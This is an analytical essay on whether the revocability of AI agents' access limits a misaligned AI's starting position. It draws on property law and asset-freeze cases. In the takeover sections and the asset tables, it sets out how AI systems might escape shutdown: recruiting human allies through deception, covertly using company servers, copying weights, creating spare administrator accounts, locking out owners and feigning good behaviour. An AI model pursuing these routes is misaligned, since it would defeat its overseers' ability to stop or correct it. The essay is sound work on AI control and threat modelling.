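# Owned Resources and Revocable Access: What an AI System's Starting Position Is Worth

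## What AI systems use, who grants it, and the argument from revocability

An AI model on its own is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that come out of training. The weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable chips and supplies power. An AI agent is a model running inside software that lets it take an action, see the result and choose the next action, for as long as a task needs. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as autonomous programs with access to a user's computer, files and online services. Someone other than the agent owns all of these, as well as the chips it runs on and the money it spends.

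The people who grant an AI system what it uses can usually take it back. Such access is revocable, meaning that someone else can decide to end it. If the system has outright control of something, nobody else can end its use merely by deciding to. Some writers find this difference reassuring because, if an AI system turned against the people it works for, they could close its accounts and switch off its machines, so whatever it had at the start wouldn't count for much. Others think this reassurance is mostly false.

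### One task and everything it runs on

Suppose a small company wants a booking website, and an employee asks a coding agent to build it and put it online at a new address. The agent can easily write the code, but somebody also has to open a hosting account, pay for it and hand over a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or a computer system. A person used to have to do these tasks, but on 30 April 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe removed that need for most of them.

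As Cloudflare (2026) describes the process, the employee signs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build. The agent picks the services it needs from a catalog. Stripe vouches for the employee's identity, and Cloudflare then opens an account. If the company already has one, the employee gets a request to link it. Cloudflare sends back an API token, a credential for software, which the agent can use immediately. Stripe also provides a payment token, so the agent never sees a card number. The agent then buys the domain name and puts the site online. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, but otherwise the agent needs no further human action. By default, it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

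The job still rests on a long list of things that other people control:

| What the agent uses | What it does in this task | Who can end the use |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They make up the model | The developer, if it has kept them to itself; for an open-weight model, whose developer has published them, only whoever runs the copy |
| Rented chips | They run the model | The company renting them, the cloud provider, a state with power over either |
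| Electricity | It powers the chips | The data center's owner, the utility, a state |
| Hosting account | It holds the website | The user, Cloudflare, a court |
| API token | It lets the agent into the account | The user or Cloudflare |
| Payment method | It pays for hosting and the domain | The user, Stripe, the bank, a state that freezes funds |
| Domain name | It gives the site an address | The user, the registrar, a court |
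| Permission to act | It covers building, buying and publishing | The user or the operator |

Three parties in the table are the agent's principals, the people or organizations on whose behalf it acts and who can instruct it or withdraw what it uses. The developer trained the model and sets limits on what operators may do with it. The operator, which may also be the developer, runs or deploys the model, in this case as a coding agent, and sets limits on what users may do with the agent. The user is the company that needs a website built, and it gives the agent its task. Cloudflare, the bank and the utility can also cut the agent off, but they aren't principals because the agent doesn't work for them.

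The agent is in a very weak position for this task, because it needs several parties to keep cooperating and any one of them can make the task fail. But when one party withdraws, what the others provide doesn't always end. If the user cancels the API token, the model keeps running and can go on with other work. If the operator stops the model, the website stays up, the domain stays registered and the monthly charges continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that stopping a component is different from stopping the process it takes part in.

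### Starting positions, rich and poor

An AI system's starting position is the set of resources and permissions it can use when it first begins to act against its principals. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, split this into affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system, and permissions are the authorizations to use them. For example, an agent might be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. The distinction matters because affordances and permissions do not always match in practice, and a system acting against its principals has no reason to stay within its permissions where no technical control enforces them.

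One of their examples of an affordance is the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials, which they say would let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. They published that in November 2025, and by the following spring a product offering this ability was in open beta.

The booking-site agent has a poor starting position, with one hosting account and a hundred dollars a month. An agent that manages a developer's research computers, or moves supplies for an army, has a rich one. Even a rich position falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, a term made common by Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that means enough of a lead in power to dominate the world. The serious worry is that a system could turn a rich starting position into a decisive advantage, or into some other catastrophe, before people took the position away.

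*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses a distinction from political philosophy between power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Money, computers and accounts give an AI system power-to, but they don't by themselves give it power over the people who supply them. As long as those people can close the account, they have leverage over the system.

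### The argument in five premises

People usually make the argument from revocability in half a sentence, something like "we could just unplug it". A reconstruction that gets all the way to the conclusion needs five premises:

1. AI systems hold everything they use through people, or depend on people to keep it working.
2. Those people can withdraw it.
3. They would withdraw it in time.
4. The withdrawal would last.
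5. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would need the assets for longer than withdrawal takes.

Therefore a rich starting position is worth little to an AI system that acts against its principals.

Premises 3 and 5 both depend on timing. Let *W* be the access window, the time from the first misuse of access until its revocation takes effect, and let *T* be how long the system needs the assets to do catastrophic damage. The argument requires *W* < *T*. *W* includes the time people take to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. *T* depends on the system's abilities and the kind of damage. Premises 1 and 2 don't determine either quantity, so someone can agree that people own every chip and every bank account and still reject the conclusion.

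The argument can also fail for one asset and hold for the rest. Money that no bank could freeze would be an exception to premise 2, but it wouldn't help an AI system much if the operator could still stop the model.

Premise 1 is partly a legal question and partly a physical one. The sections on ownership and permission, on legal ownership by AI, and on cryptocurrency cover whether an AI system could hold anything without a human intermediary. The section on infrastructure covers the physical question, including the possibility of what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, systems that could keep themselves going if every human died. The comparison case for premise 2 is human property, which states and banks can also take. Premise 3 depends on how fast real revocations have gone, whether an organization would be willing to switch off a system it relies on, and how much influence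 an AI system has over the people who would give the order. The section on many operators running the same model tests premise 4, because one operator's decision binds only that operator. A separate section covers premise 5 and examines whether brief access would be enough. The section on the value of withdrawable assets examines the inference from these premises to "worth little".

### Who comes close to it, and who rejects it

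The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI in mid-2025, he proposes that people not give agents much power in the first place. His method is least privilege, a standard security rule under which each worker or program gets only the access its task requires. Lee thinks the rule suits agents better than it suits employees, because an organization can make a fresh copy of the agent for every task, confine it to its own virtual machine and delete it afterwards. People would still review any important proposal before anyone carried it out. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, comes close to premise 1. It pictures the would-be AI conqueror as a villain so frail that it can't perform one physical action without a machine or an accomplice.

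Lee's article also contains a little evidence against its own position. Lee had been testing Claude Code, a coding agent that asked for approval before running risky commands. Lee often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do, got tired of being asked, and started granting blanket permission for many common commands. Lee answers that the sandbox makes such approvals unnecessary. That is fair, but a reader points out in a comment that a sandbox only works on a system that can't hack its way out. Governments' advisers treat the ability to withdraw access as something that takes work to secure. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists both least privilege and "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing agents.

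Bales takes a middle position, expecting that people would retaliate against an AI system that used force, perhaps by trying to shut it down and with the help of other AI systems. Bales concludes that such a system might do better to trade.

On the other side, IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* says that switching off a superintelligent machine would not work. Dan Hendrycks, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), predicts that self-preserving agents will persuade their overseers never to deactivate them and will work their way into power grids and financial systems. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the off switch a useful safeguard, but one that assumes people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and stop it without creating a worse hazard. *Technical Requirements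 for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says shutdown is fairly straightforward while AI systems stay inside data centers and much harder once they have spread to personal computers. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to keep widening AI systems' access, until some system has so much that a single malfunction could cause people to lose control.

### Karnofsky's case

The main statement of the opposing view is Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumes AI systems that can do roughly what a remote worker can, so the argument doesn't require superintelligence. He supposes for the sake of argument that these systems coordinate against humanity, and asks how many there would be.

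The estimate borrows its figures from a report by Cotra. If training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky says this is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research how to run more copies per chip.

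That striking number counts the copies a developer could run on its own machines, so every copy starts out with revocable access. Karnofsky concedes that if the plot became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems would need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could operate safe from shutdown, and he suggests several ways to get one. They might use deception, threats or honest promises to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. They might exploit security holes so that a company's servers did the AI systems' work while appearing to do the company's. If they already operated enough military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government. Until they had a headquarters, they would mostly behave well, much as a population on the edge of revolt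 avoids isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems work through human allies, doesn't require any AI system to legally own anything. This route barely affects the first two of the five premises, since a person owns the headquarters and a person or a state could take it away. But it casts doubt on premise 3, because the ally doesn't want to revoke anything, the authorities see an ordinary business, and the AI systems have given nobody else a reason to act.

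Lee has answered the essay directly, in the comments under another Understanding AI article. Lee supposes that the AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and argues that it still couldn't just build factories for killer robots. Large factories need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and the workers would figure out what they were making and report it. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and governments would notice the deliveries. Scattered workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

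This is a good reply to the robot army scenario, because *T* for building one is probably years and the work is hard to hide. It is much weaker against the other items on Karnofsky's list, which include biological weapons and the infiltration of computer systems worldwide. Neither requires a large factory or workforce, so Lee's tripwires might never go off. Lee doesn't believe in superintelligence or in a sudden runaway in AI ability, and a reader who does will put *T* lower in every case. The disagreement is smaller on biology, though, because in a 2025 article Lee takes the threat of novel viruses seriously enough to suggest more surveillance and regulation of the laboratories that could make them.

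## Ownership, control and permission

In Karnofsky's scenario, a human ally buys land and AI systems run a headquarters on it. Either could be said to "have" the place. The ally has a legal right to it, which a court would uphold. The AI systems have factual control, because they decide what happens there. They also have the ally's permission to be there, which the ally could withdraw.

Right, control and permission often come together, but someone can have one without another. A house guest has permission to use the kitchen but no right to it. A car thief controls the car without right or permission, while the owner still has a right to it but no control. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘economics of property rights’ devalues property and legal rights*, notes that legal theorists have long distinguished possession, the control of a resource, from property, which involves legally sanctioned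 rights. The argument from revocability tends to mix the two. "AI systems own nothing" is about rights and "we could switch them off" is about control, so the first could be true and the second false.

### Revocability in Hohfeld's terms

Lawyers use the word "right" for at least four different things, as the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). Each of the four puts some other person in a matching position:

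- A claim is a right against somebody. If X has a claim that Y stay off X's land, Y has a duty to stay off.
- A privilege is the absence of a duty. X may walk on the land, and Y has no claim that X keep off it.
- A power is the ability to change a legal relation by choosing to, as X does by selling the land. Anyone whose position the holder can change in this way has a liability, which here means only exposure to the change and has nothing to do with owing damages.
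- An immunity is freedom from someone else's power. Y can't sell X's land, so X has an immunity against Y.

Hohfeld's best example is a shrimp salad. Suppose its four owners tell X to eat it if he can, but don't promise not to interfere. X has a privilege, so eating the salad wrongs nobody. But X has no claim, so if one of the owners holds on to the dish, that doesn't wrong X either. An AI agent's use of a hosting account is a lot like this. The user has told it to go ahead and could close the account halfway through the job without wronging it. (Strictly, the agent can't hold even the privilege unless the law makes it a person, which some people propose.)

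If a permission is revocable, someone else has a power to end it, and whoever relies on it has a liability. If it is irrevocable, the holder has an immunity. In Hohfeld's example of the difference, A offers to sell B land worth $15,000 for $10,000. B can bind A by posting a letter of acceptance, and Hohfeld values that position at about $5,000, even though A can destroy it by withdrawing the offer first. If B pays A to keep the offer open for a fixed period, B has an option, which A can't withdraw. The option gives B the same power to accept as the offer did, and adds only protection against withdrawal.

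An immunity holds only against particular people. A landowner has one against the neighbors but not against a sheriff with a court order to sell the land. So a claim that an AI system's access is irrevocable should specify who can't revoke it. The developer of an open-weight model can't revoke a downloaded copy's access, but the person running the copy can.

Hohfeld also insisted on separating legal relations from physical facts. A cloud provider that has promised not to disconnect a customer can still do so and pay damages. A company that has lost the only password to its server may have every legal power over the server but no quick way to exercise those powers. The only direct constraint on an AI system willing to break the law is what people can physically do. The law still constrains the system indirectly by affecting what providers, banks and police are willing to do.

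### Honoré's incidents of ownership

Hohfeld's terms describe single relations, whereas ownership is a large collection of them. The usual list comes from the 1961 essay "Ownership" by Tony Honoré, later Regius Professor of Civil Law at Oxford, whom Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, describes as internationally known for work on the subject. Honoré lists eleven "incidents", the features that make up full ownership in a mature legal system. An AI agent's access has few of them:

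| Incident | What an owner has | What an AI agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Exclusive control of the thing | At most factual control, which others may share |
| Use | Freedom to use it as they like | Use for the task in hand |
| Management | A say in who else uses it and how | Sometimes, if the agent can open accounts or set permissions |
| Income | Whatever the thing earns | Nothing; the earnings go to the account's owner |
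| Capital | The right to sell, consume or destroy it | No right, but often the ability, for example to delete a database |
| Security | Immunity from having others take it at will | Nothing |
| Transmissibility | The ability to pass it on to successors | No right, though the agent can give a password to another agent |
| Absence of term | An interest with no end date | Seldom; tokens expire and tasks end |
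| Ban on harmful use | A duty not to harm others with it | The duty falls on people |
| Liability to execution | Exposure to creditors | The owner's creditors can take a server while the agent is using it |
| Residuary character | The return of any rights lent to others | Nothing; everything returns to the people who granted it |

Honoré didn't think ownership required every incident, so counting the missing ones proves little. The most important one here is security, which is an immunity in Hohfeld's terms. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* translates all the standard incidents into Hohfeld's terms and argues that the "bundle of rights" is a mixture of claims, privileges, powers and immunities, along with their counterparts.

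An employee with an assigned office is in a similar position. As *Economic property rights* points out, the employee can use the room but can't transfer it to anyone. The comparison is weakest in the "capital" row, because an employee would struggle to demolish the office, whereas an agent with an administrator's credential may be able to destroy in seconds something it could never lawfully sell.

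### Ability without right

In the table, an AI agent appears to own almost nothing, yet agents get a great deal done. Ribot and Peluso's *A Theory of Access* (2003), though developed for natural resources, explains this better than property law does. It defines access as the ability to benefit from things, whereas property, in the classical definition it describes, is the right to benefit from them.

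Ribot and Peluso needed a separate word because the people who hold the rights are often not the people who benefit. In a later essay, they point out that someone can have a formal right to harvest a forest and still get nothing from it because they lack workers or a market. People can also benefit without having a right. Hansen, Myers and Chhotray (2020), in *Access revisited*, explain that the theory includes theft among the ways of gaining access, partly because one group may regard as legitimate what another calls stealing. People also gain access through technology, capital, markets, labor, knowledge, authority, social identity and personal relationships.

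This theory suits an agent that owns nothing but uses a lot. The booking-site agent from the earlier example gets its hosting account through the company's money, the employee's authority and Stripe's verification of the employee's identity. It also contributes its own knowledge. The agent owns none of this. The theory also suggests that legal ownership alone might do an AI system little good. An AI system that owned a factory would hardly benefit from it if no one would work there, sell it materials or buy its products.

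Ribot and Peluso distinguish controlling access, which means deciding what access other people have, from maintaining it, which means spending effort or resources to keep one's own. In a factory, the owners control access to the machines, and the workers maintain theirs by working. An AI agent maintains its access mostly by being useful. The systems in Karnofsky's scenario also do this while they wait, which is one reason good behavior is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had a headquarters.

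Ribot and Peluso discuss a case in which owners revoked access that was about to become a right. Black farm workers in South Africa lived and kept cattle on white farmers' land in return for unpaid labor. When land reform promised to formalize their rights, landowners evicted workers, refused to take back those who had left, and converted livestock farms to game farming. In Hohfeld's terms, the owners used their power before the law could take it away. Even where an arrangement is not unjust, anyone who expects to lose the ability to revoke something has a reason to revoke it now, so an AI system that was making its access permanent would have a reason to hide this.

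Two agents that can do the same things today have the same access under Ribot and Peluso's definition, even if one could lose it tomorrow. The law of permission covers this difference in whether access can be revoked.

### When a permission can end

In law, a license is permission to do something on another person's property. The leading case on ending one is *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), an English decision reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Licences General*. Wood had paid a guinea for a ticket to the enclosure at Doncaster races. During the races the steward, Lord Eglintoun, ordered him to leave. When he refused, a police officer took him by the arm and forced him out, and nobody refunded the guinea. The court held that the removal was lawful because a bare license transfers nothing to its holder. In the words of an older judgment that the court relied on, it "only makes an action lawful, which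 without it had been unlawful". Paying for the ticket might have let Wood sue for breach of contract, but it didn't entitle him to stay.

The court contrasted this with *Wood v Manley*, in which a landlord had seized a tenant's hay for unpaid rent and sold it. The tenant agreed that the buyer could leave the hay on the land until late March and come to fetch it, but then locked the gate. The buyer broke the gate open, and the courts ruled for the buyer. The buyer now owned the hay, and that ownership came with permission to collect it. Lawyers call this permission a license coupled with an interest, and the person who gave it generally can't revoke it.

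Courts have since disagreed about tickets. In 1913 the U.S. Supreme Court kept to the old rule in another racetrack case, *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club*, holding that a ticket holder whom the track turns away can only sue for breach of contract. Two years later the English Court of Appeal took a different view in the case of a man whom cinema staff had lifted out of his seat. According to the majority judgment reprinted by legalguide.ie, he had paid to see the whole show, so the cinema had in effect agreed not to revoke his license before the end. English courts have gone further since then. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 11 Interactive key cases* includes a case in which a court ordered the owner of a hall to honor a political party's booking.

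The rule about the hay protects owners, so an AI system that owns nothing can't use it. The system's human customers may get some protection, which may benefit the system indirectly. If a company has prepaid for a year of server time, a court might stop the provider from backing out, and the company's agent could then keep running on those servers. But the contract wouldn't stop the company from shutting down its own agent. Contracts can stop one party from revoking access, but they are unlikely to stop everyone who could.

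### When authority to act can end

In law, an agent is someone who can change a principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract on the principal's behalf. Hohfeld describes this as granting powers to the agent and creating matching liabilities in the principal. An AI agent that places an order isn't a legal agent unless the law recognizes it as one, but the rules on ending authority are still useful because they cover delegates who want to keep acting after the principal has told them to stop.

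The modern English case is *Bailey v Angove's* (UK Supreme Court, 2016). Angove's, an Australian winemaker, employed an English company, D&D Wines, which collected payments from customers. D&D became insolvent and Angove's ended the agreement. D&D's liquidators argued unsuccessfully that its authority to collect outstanding payments had survived. Mondaq's *The law of agency* quotes Lord Sumption's general rule that a principal can revoke an agent's authority even if their contract makes it irrevocable. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* (2016) adds that doing so breaches the contract but generally still ends the authority.

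There is an exception for authority given as security, such as to let the agent recover a debt. D&D deducted its commission from what it collected, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court considers the irrevocability of an agent's authority* explains that the court regarded this as a payment mechanism. Customers could also pay Angove's directly, so D&D's authority to collect was hardly a security.

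The U.S. Supreme Court's 1823 decision in *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* shows the limits of the exception most clearly. In January 1820 Hunt lent Rousmanier $1,450. Rousmanier offered a mortgage on his share of a ship, but a lawyer advised them that a power of attorney to sell the share would work just as well and avoid changing the ship's papers. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid $200 of this loan and a later one, and his administrators forbade the sale. The court held that a power given as security is irrevocable while the person who gave it is alive, but ends at that person's death unless its holder has an interest in the thing itself. Hunt had only a power to sell in Rousmanier's name, so it ended when Rousmanier died.

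Legal authority can end automatically when the person who gave it dies, but software access usually continues until someone ends it. An API token with no expiry date, for example, works until someone cancels it. If a small company collapses and everyone leaves, its AI agents may no longer have authority to act but still have all their access, as long as someone's card is being charged for the services they use.

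### Four tests for any asset

Four questions help show how hard it would be to get something back from an AI system: who can end the system's use of it, how fast, what they would lose by doing so, and whether the system could regain it. Legal categories don't show how hard that would be.

Any answer to who can stop an AI system has to include whether one party can do it alone. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of acting when it should, independently of the others. If an agent depends on three parties and any one can stop it, it keeps its access only if all three fail to act, which has a 0.1³, or one in a thousand, chance of happening. If three parties each run a copy of a model instead, and all three have to stop their own, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The parties probably aren't fully independent, since they may well follow the same news and make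 the same mistakes. If they always acted or failed together, both figures would be 10%.

"How fast" covers only the last part of the access window, from the decision to its effect. The law sometimes delays that effect. In a 1948 case that legalguide.ie also reprints, Viscount Simon said that a person crossing a field with the owner's permission doesn't become a trespasser halfway across because the owner has changed their mind. A notice period in a hosting contract creates a similar delay. "At what cost" matters because people put off decisions that hurt them. "Whether the user can regain it" distinguishes revocation from an interruption.

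The answers below are rough judgments about typical cases, and the times assume that somebody has already decided to act:

| Asset | Who can end the use | How fast | Cost to them | Can the AI system regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company API key | The company or the service that issued the key | Seconds to minutes | Other software using the key stops until someone replaces it | Only with a new key |
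| Rented server | The customer, the cloud provider, a court | Minutes, or longer if the contract requires notice | The customer loses whatever else runs there | Yes, if it can pay another provider and pass its checks |
| Weights copied to outside machines | Whoever runs each copy, or a state that finds it | Minutes per machine, plus the search | Little per machine, a lot for the search | Yes, while one copy survives and there are chips to run it |
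| Bank account in a person's name | The person, the bank, a court | Minutes to days; money already spent may be gone | The person may lose the use of their own money | Only through someone else's account |
| Warehouse robot | The owner, or anyone who can safely reach the switch | Seconds to hours | Work stops | Only if someone restarts it or the system can do so remotely |
| Administrator account on a company network | Other administrators | Minutes, unless the agent has locked them out | Systems that rely on the account may fail | Yes, if it created spare accounts |
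| Confidential document the agent has copied elsewhere | Whoever holds each copy | Unknown, since the copies may be anywhere | Mostly the search | Yes, from any remaining copy |
| Stolen password | The rightful user or the service | Minutes | Almost nothing | By stealing another |

The copied weights and the copied document are the hardest to take away because both are information. A user loses a server when its owner takes it back, but deleting one copy of a file doesn't affect the others. Secret keys to cryptocurrency are also information, but they need separate treatment because no issuer can cancel them. Even copied weights need chips and electricity to run, and a system that needs several resources at once is only as secure as the least secure of them, unless it can replace that resource before it has to stop.

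### Hard cases

A stolen credential gives an AI system control with no right or permission. Its position could hardly be weaker formally, because the rightful user can cancel the credential without giving notice or breaking a promise. The access may still last longer than access that was granted. Someone who gives an agent a password knows the agent has it and can revoke it when the job is over, while someone who doesn't know about a theft has no reason to act. The table's figure of "minutes" for a stolen password is correct but misleading, because it counts only from the decision to cancel the password, and nearly all of the access window comes before that.

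A credential that gives more access than its owner intended is far more common. Suppose an employee gives an agent an administrator's password so that it can fix one setting. The agent has permission to change only that setting, but it has control of the whole system. Hohfeld describes a landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z. The landowner still has the legal power to sell to Z, but no longer has the privilege as far as Y is concerned. The promise prevents the sale only if the landowner keeps it. An instruction to change only the one setting likewise works only if the agent obeys it, which is the argument for Lee's rule of least privilege.

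An agent could also lock out the owner, for example by changing the passwords on a company's server. The company would still have every incident on Honoré's list that the law can give it, but the agent would control the server. How bad this is depends on who can reach the hardware. If the machine is in the company's own basement, someone can unplug it. If it is in a rented data center, the company has to persuade the provider that it is the real customer, and the agent may be using the customer's credentials to claim otherwise.

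## How secure human property is by comparison

Other people can take away most of what humans own, just as they can take away what an AI system uses. A savings account is a record in a bank's computer, and a court can order the bank to freeze it. Owning a house depends on being listed in the land registry and on the police being willing to remove anyone else who moves in. According to the parity argument, an AI agent's delegated access therefore differs from human property only in degree.

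Property can be worth a lot even if others can take it away. Business owners have built business empires, and a few have paid for coups, with money that a bank could have frozen. Showing that an AI system's assets are revocable therefore doesn't show that they are worth little. Anyone who argues that they are has to find some further difference between property and access.

### Property as a creation of law

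The best support for parity comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, who wrote in *Principles of the Civil Code* that "property and law are born together, and die together." He thought that owning a thing means being able to count on benefiting from it, and that only law makes this expectation reliable, since nobody can guard their belongings against everyone stronger. David Hume had already argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that property rests on convention. People come to leave each other's possessions alone without promising to, much as two rowers fall into the same stroke, because each can see that it only works if both do it. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel apply a similar idea to tax in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), arguing that people have no claim to their pretax income that is independent of the legal system, taxes included.

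If property is an expectation, it comes in degrees, and an agent with a hosting account has a weak form of it. Bentham, who saw property this way, still considered security the main aim of the law and thought equality should give way when the two conflict. Something can exist only by convention and still be very hard for any one person to end, as English grammar is. So the parity argument needs more than the premise that property is conventional. It also matters how many people have to agree before an owner loses something, how quickly they can act, and what the owner can do about it.

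### How quickly owners have lost their property

In early 2022, truckers and other opponents of Canada's Covid-19 rules blocked the center of Ottawa and several border crossings. The federal government declared an emergency on 14 February. The next day it issued the *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), which took effect immediately. The order required banks, insurers, crowdfunding sites and payment companies to stop dealing with the property, including virtual currency, of anyone who took part directly or indirectly in the banned protests.

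No judge had to approve a freeze. The RCMP, Canada's national police, supplied names, but according to its *Enforcement under the Emergencies Act* (2022), the banks were responsible for deciding which accounts to freeze. The banks didn't know how to decide. The Federal Court of Appeal later found that the police had passed on information about some 57 people and entities and otherwise told the banks to "leverage the news". The banks froze about 257 accounts. Finance officials told a parliamentary committee that the frozen funds totalled about C$8 million.

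The freeze was brief. Banks started to release accounts on 21 February, according to Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), and the government revoked the order two days later. But while the freeze lasted, account holders had no procedure for challenging it, and they couldn't sue a bank for complying. The Canadian Press' *Inquiry into Emergencies Act rules measures applied under law were mostly justified* (2023) describes testimony that some people with frozen joint accounts struggled to pay for prescriptions. Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, accepted most of the emergency measures but thought the freezes had affected people they shouldn't have.

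The courts took much longer. In January 2024 a judge ruled that the government had lacked the authority to declare the emergency. JURIST (2024) reported that the judge also treated the freezing of accounts as a seizure that violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In January 2026 the appeal court agreed about the emergency but disagreed about the freezing. It held that the Charter's protection against unreasonable seizure covers privacy and not the enjoyment of property, so only sharing customers' financial information with the police violated that protection. The owners won, but mostly on grounds that had little to do with ownership. The outcome isn't final, because the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October to hear a further appeal, with filings due into May 2027 (*Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, 2026).

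The largest case involves Russia, an owner with an army. On 28 February 2022, four days after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the European Union banned transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves. According to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026), the EU and the G7 countries froze about €260 billion, including about €210 billion in the EU. Most of that is at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. EU governments at first had to renew the ban every six months, but since December 2025 it has had no fixed end date. At the end of September 2026, Euroclear still held €204 billion in sanctioned Russian assets, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026).

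Russia's central bank still legally owns the reserves, but more than four and a half years after the freeze it has no access to them, despite repeated lawsuits. In 2025 it sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200 billion. In July 2026 the EU responded with a rule that lets European courts forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU, as Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) explains. The central bank has challenged that rule. Its separate case against the EU Council over the ban on moving the reserves is still pending, and RAPSI's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reports that in October the court let twelve member states take part.

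Civil forfeiture affects people with much less at stake. It lets a state take property it connects with a crime without convicting the owner. In England and Wales, the available procedures include account freezing and civil recovery from people whom no court has convicted, according to the Appointed Person, an official who reports on the use of these powers. In the United States, a police officer at the roadside may make the first decision. In February 2019, police in Alabama stopped Halima Culley's son, who was driving her car, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and kept the car. The state began forfeiture proceedings ten days later. Culley got the car back as an innocent owner after about twenty months. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution guarantees owners a timely forfeiture hearing, but not an earlier one on whether the police may keep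 the car in the meantime.

In all of these cases the loss took minutes or days and the remedy took months or years. The parity argument is right that once someone with authority has decided to act, money in a bank is about as easy to cut off as a rented server.

The comparison is weaker on frequency, because human owners lose access to their property far less often than AI agents do. Canadian banks froze 257 accounts in a country of about 38 million people, which led to a public inquiry and years of litigation. Companies cancel agents' credentials whenever a task ends. Most human owners can plan decades ahead expecting to keep what they have, which is what Bentham meant by security, while an AI agent often can't plan more than a few days ahead. This is still a difference of degree, though a large one. People who think it is a difference in kind can point to three advantages of human owners: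 they have legal claims and hearings, they defend property as a group, and they go on living and thinking after they lose it.

### Whether hearings make property different

An agent has nobody to appeal to when its operator closes an account. In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit explains why this might matter even if the operator never closes one. He says that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to take the other's interests into account. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has to keep the master happy. By contrast, a state that taxes people under laws they can contest interferes with them without dominating them.

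Pettit's account gives a principled way to distinguish the owner from the agent. Both can lose what they use, but the people who take an owner's property usually have to justify it to someone. An operator who shuts down an agent's account owes the agent no explanation. (Pettit is writing about human freedom. One can use the idea to describe an agent's position without thinking that anybody wrongs the agent by switching it off.)

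Hearings sometimes change the result. In September 2026 the EU's top court ruled that Russia's autocratic regime wasn't by itself enough to justify freezing the assets of companies linked to Russia, according to Euronews' *Putin's regime not enough to freeze Russia-linked firms, EU rules* (2026). But that same month an EU court rejected the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich's latest challenge to the freezing of his assets, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Court Rejects Abramovich’s Latest Challenge to Sanctions* (2026).

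A hearing two years later is nearly useless to someone who needs the money this week. For eight days, the Canadian protesters were in much the same position as Pettit's slave, and by the time a court agreed with them, the protest was long over. A later remedy would be even less useful to an AI system acting against its principals, since it would need the assets during the access window.

Legal claims help more by making people hesitate beforehand. A bank that wrongly freezes an account may have to pay damages, which is presumably why the Canadian government protected banks from lawsuits when it wanted them to act fast. An AI agent has no legal claims of its own to cause such a delay, but it might benefit from one through a human ally, like those in Karnofsky's scenario, who would have all the claims and hearings an owner has. The lack of legal rights is therefore a real difference between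 an AI agent and an owner, but not a reliable safeguard.

### Whether owners protect one another

Hume's account suggests why taking property can be risky for the taker. Every owner benefits from a rule that possessions stay with their owners, so taking one owner's property worries the others. Something like this happened in Canada, where two civil liberties groups brought cases on behalf of the public, not to recover accounts of their own, and the provinces of Alberta and Saskatchewan intervened in the appeal.

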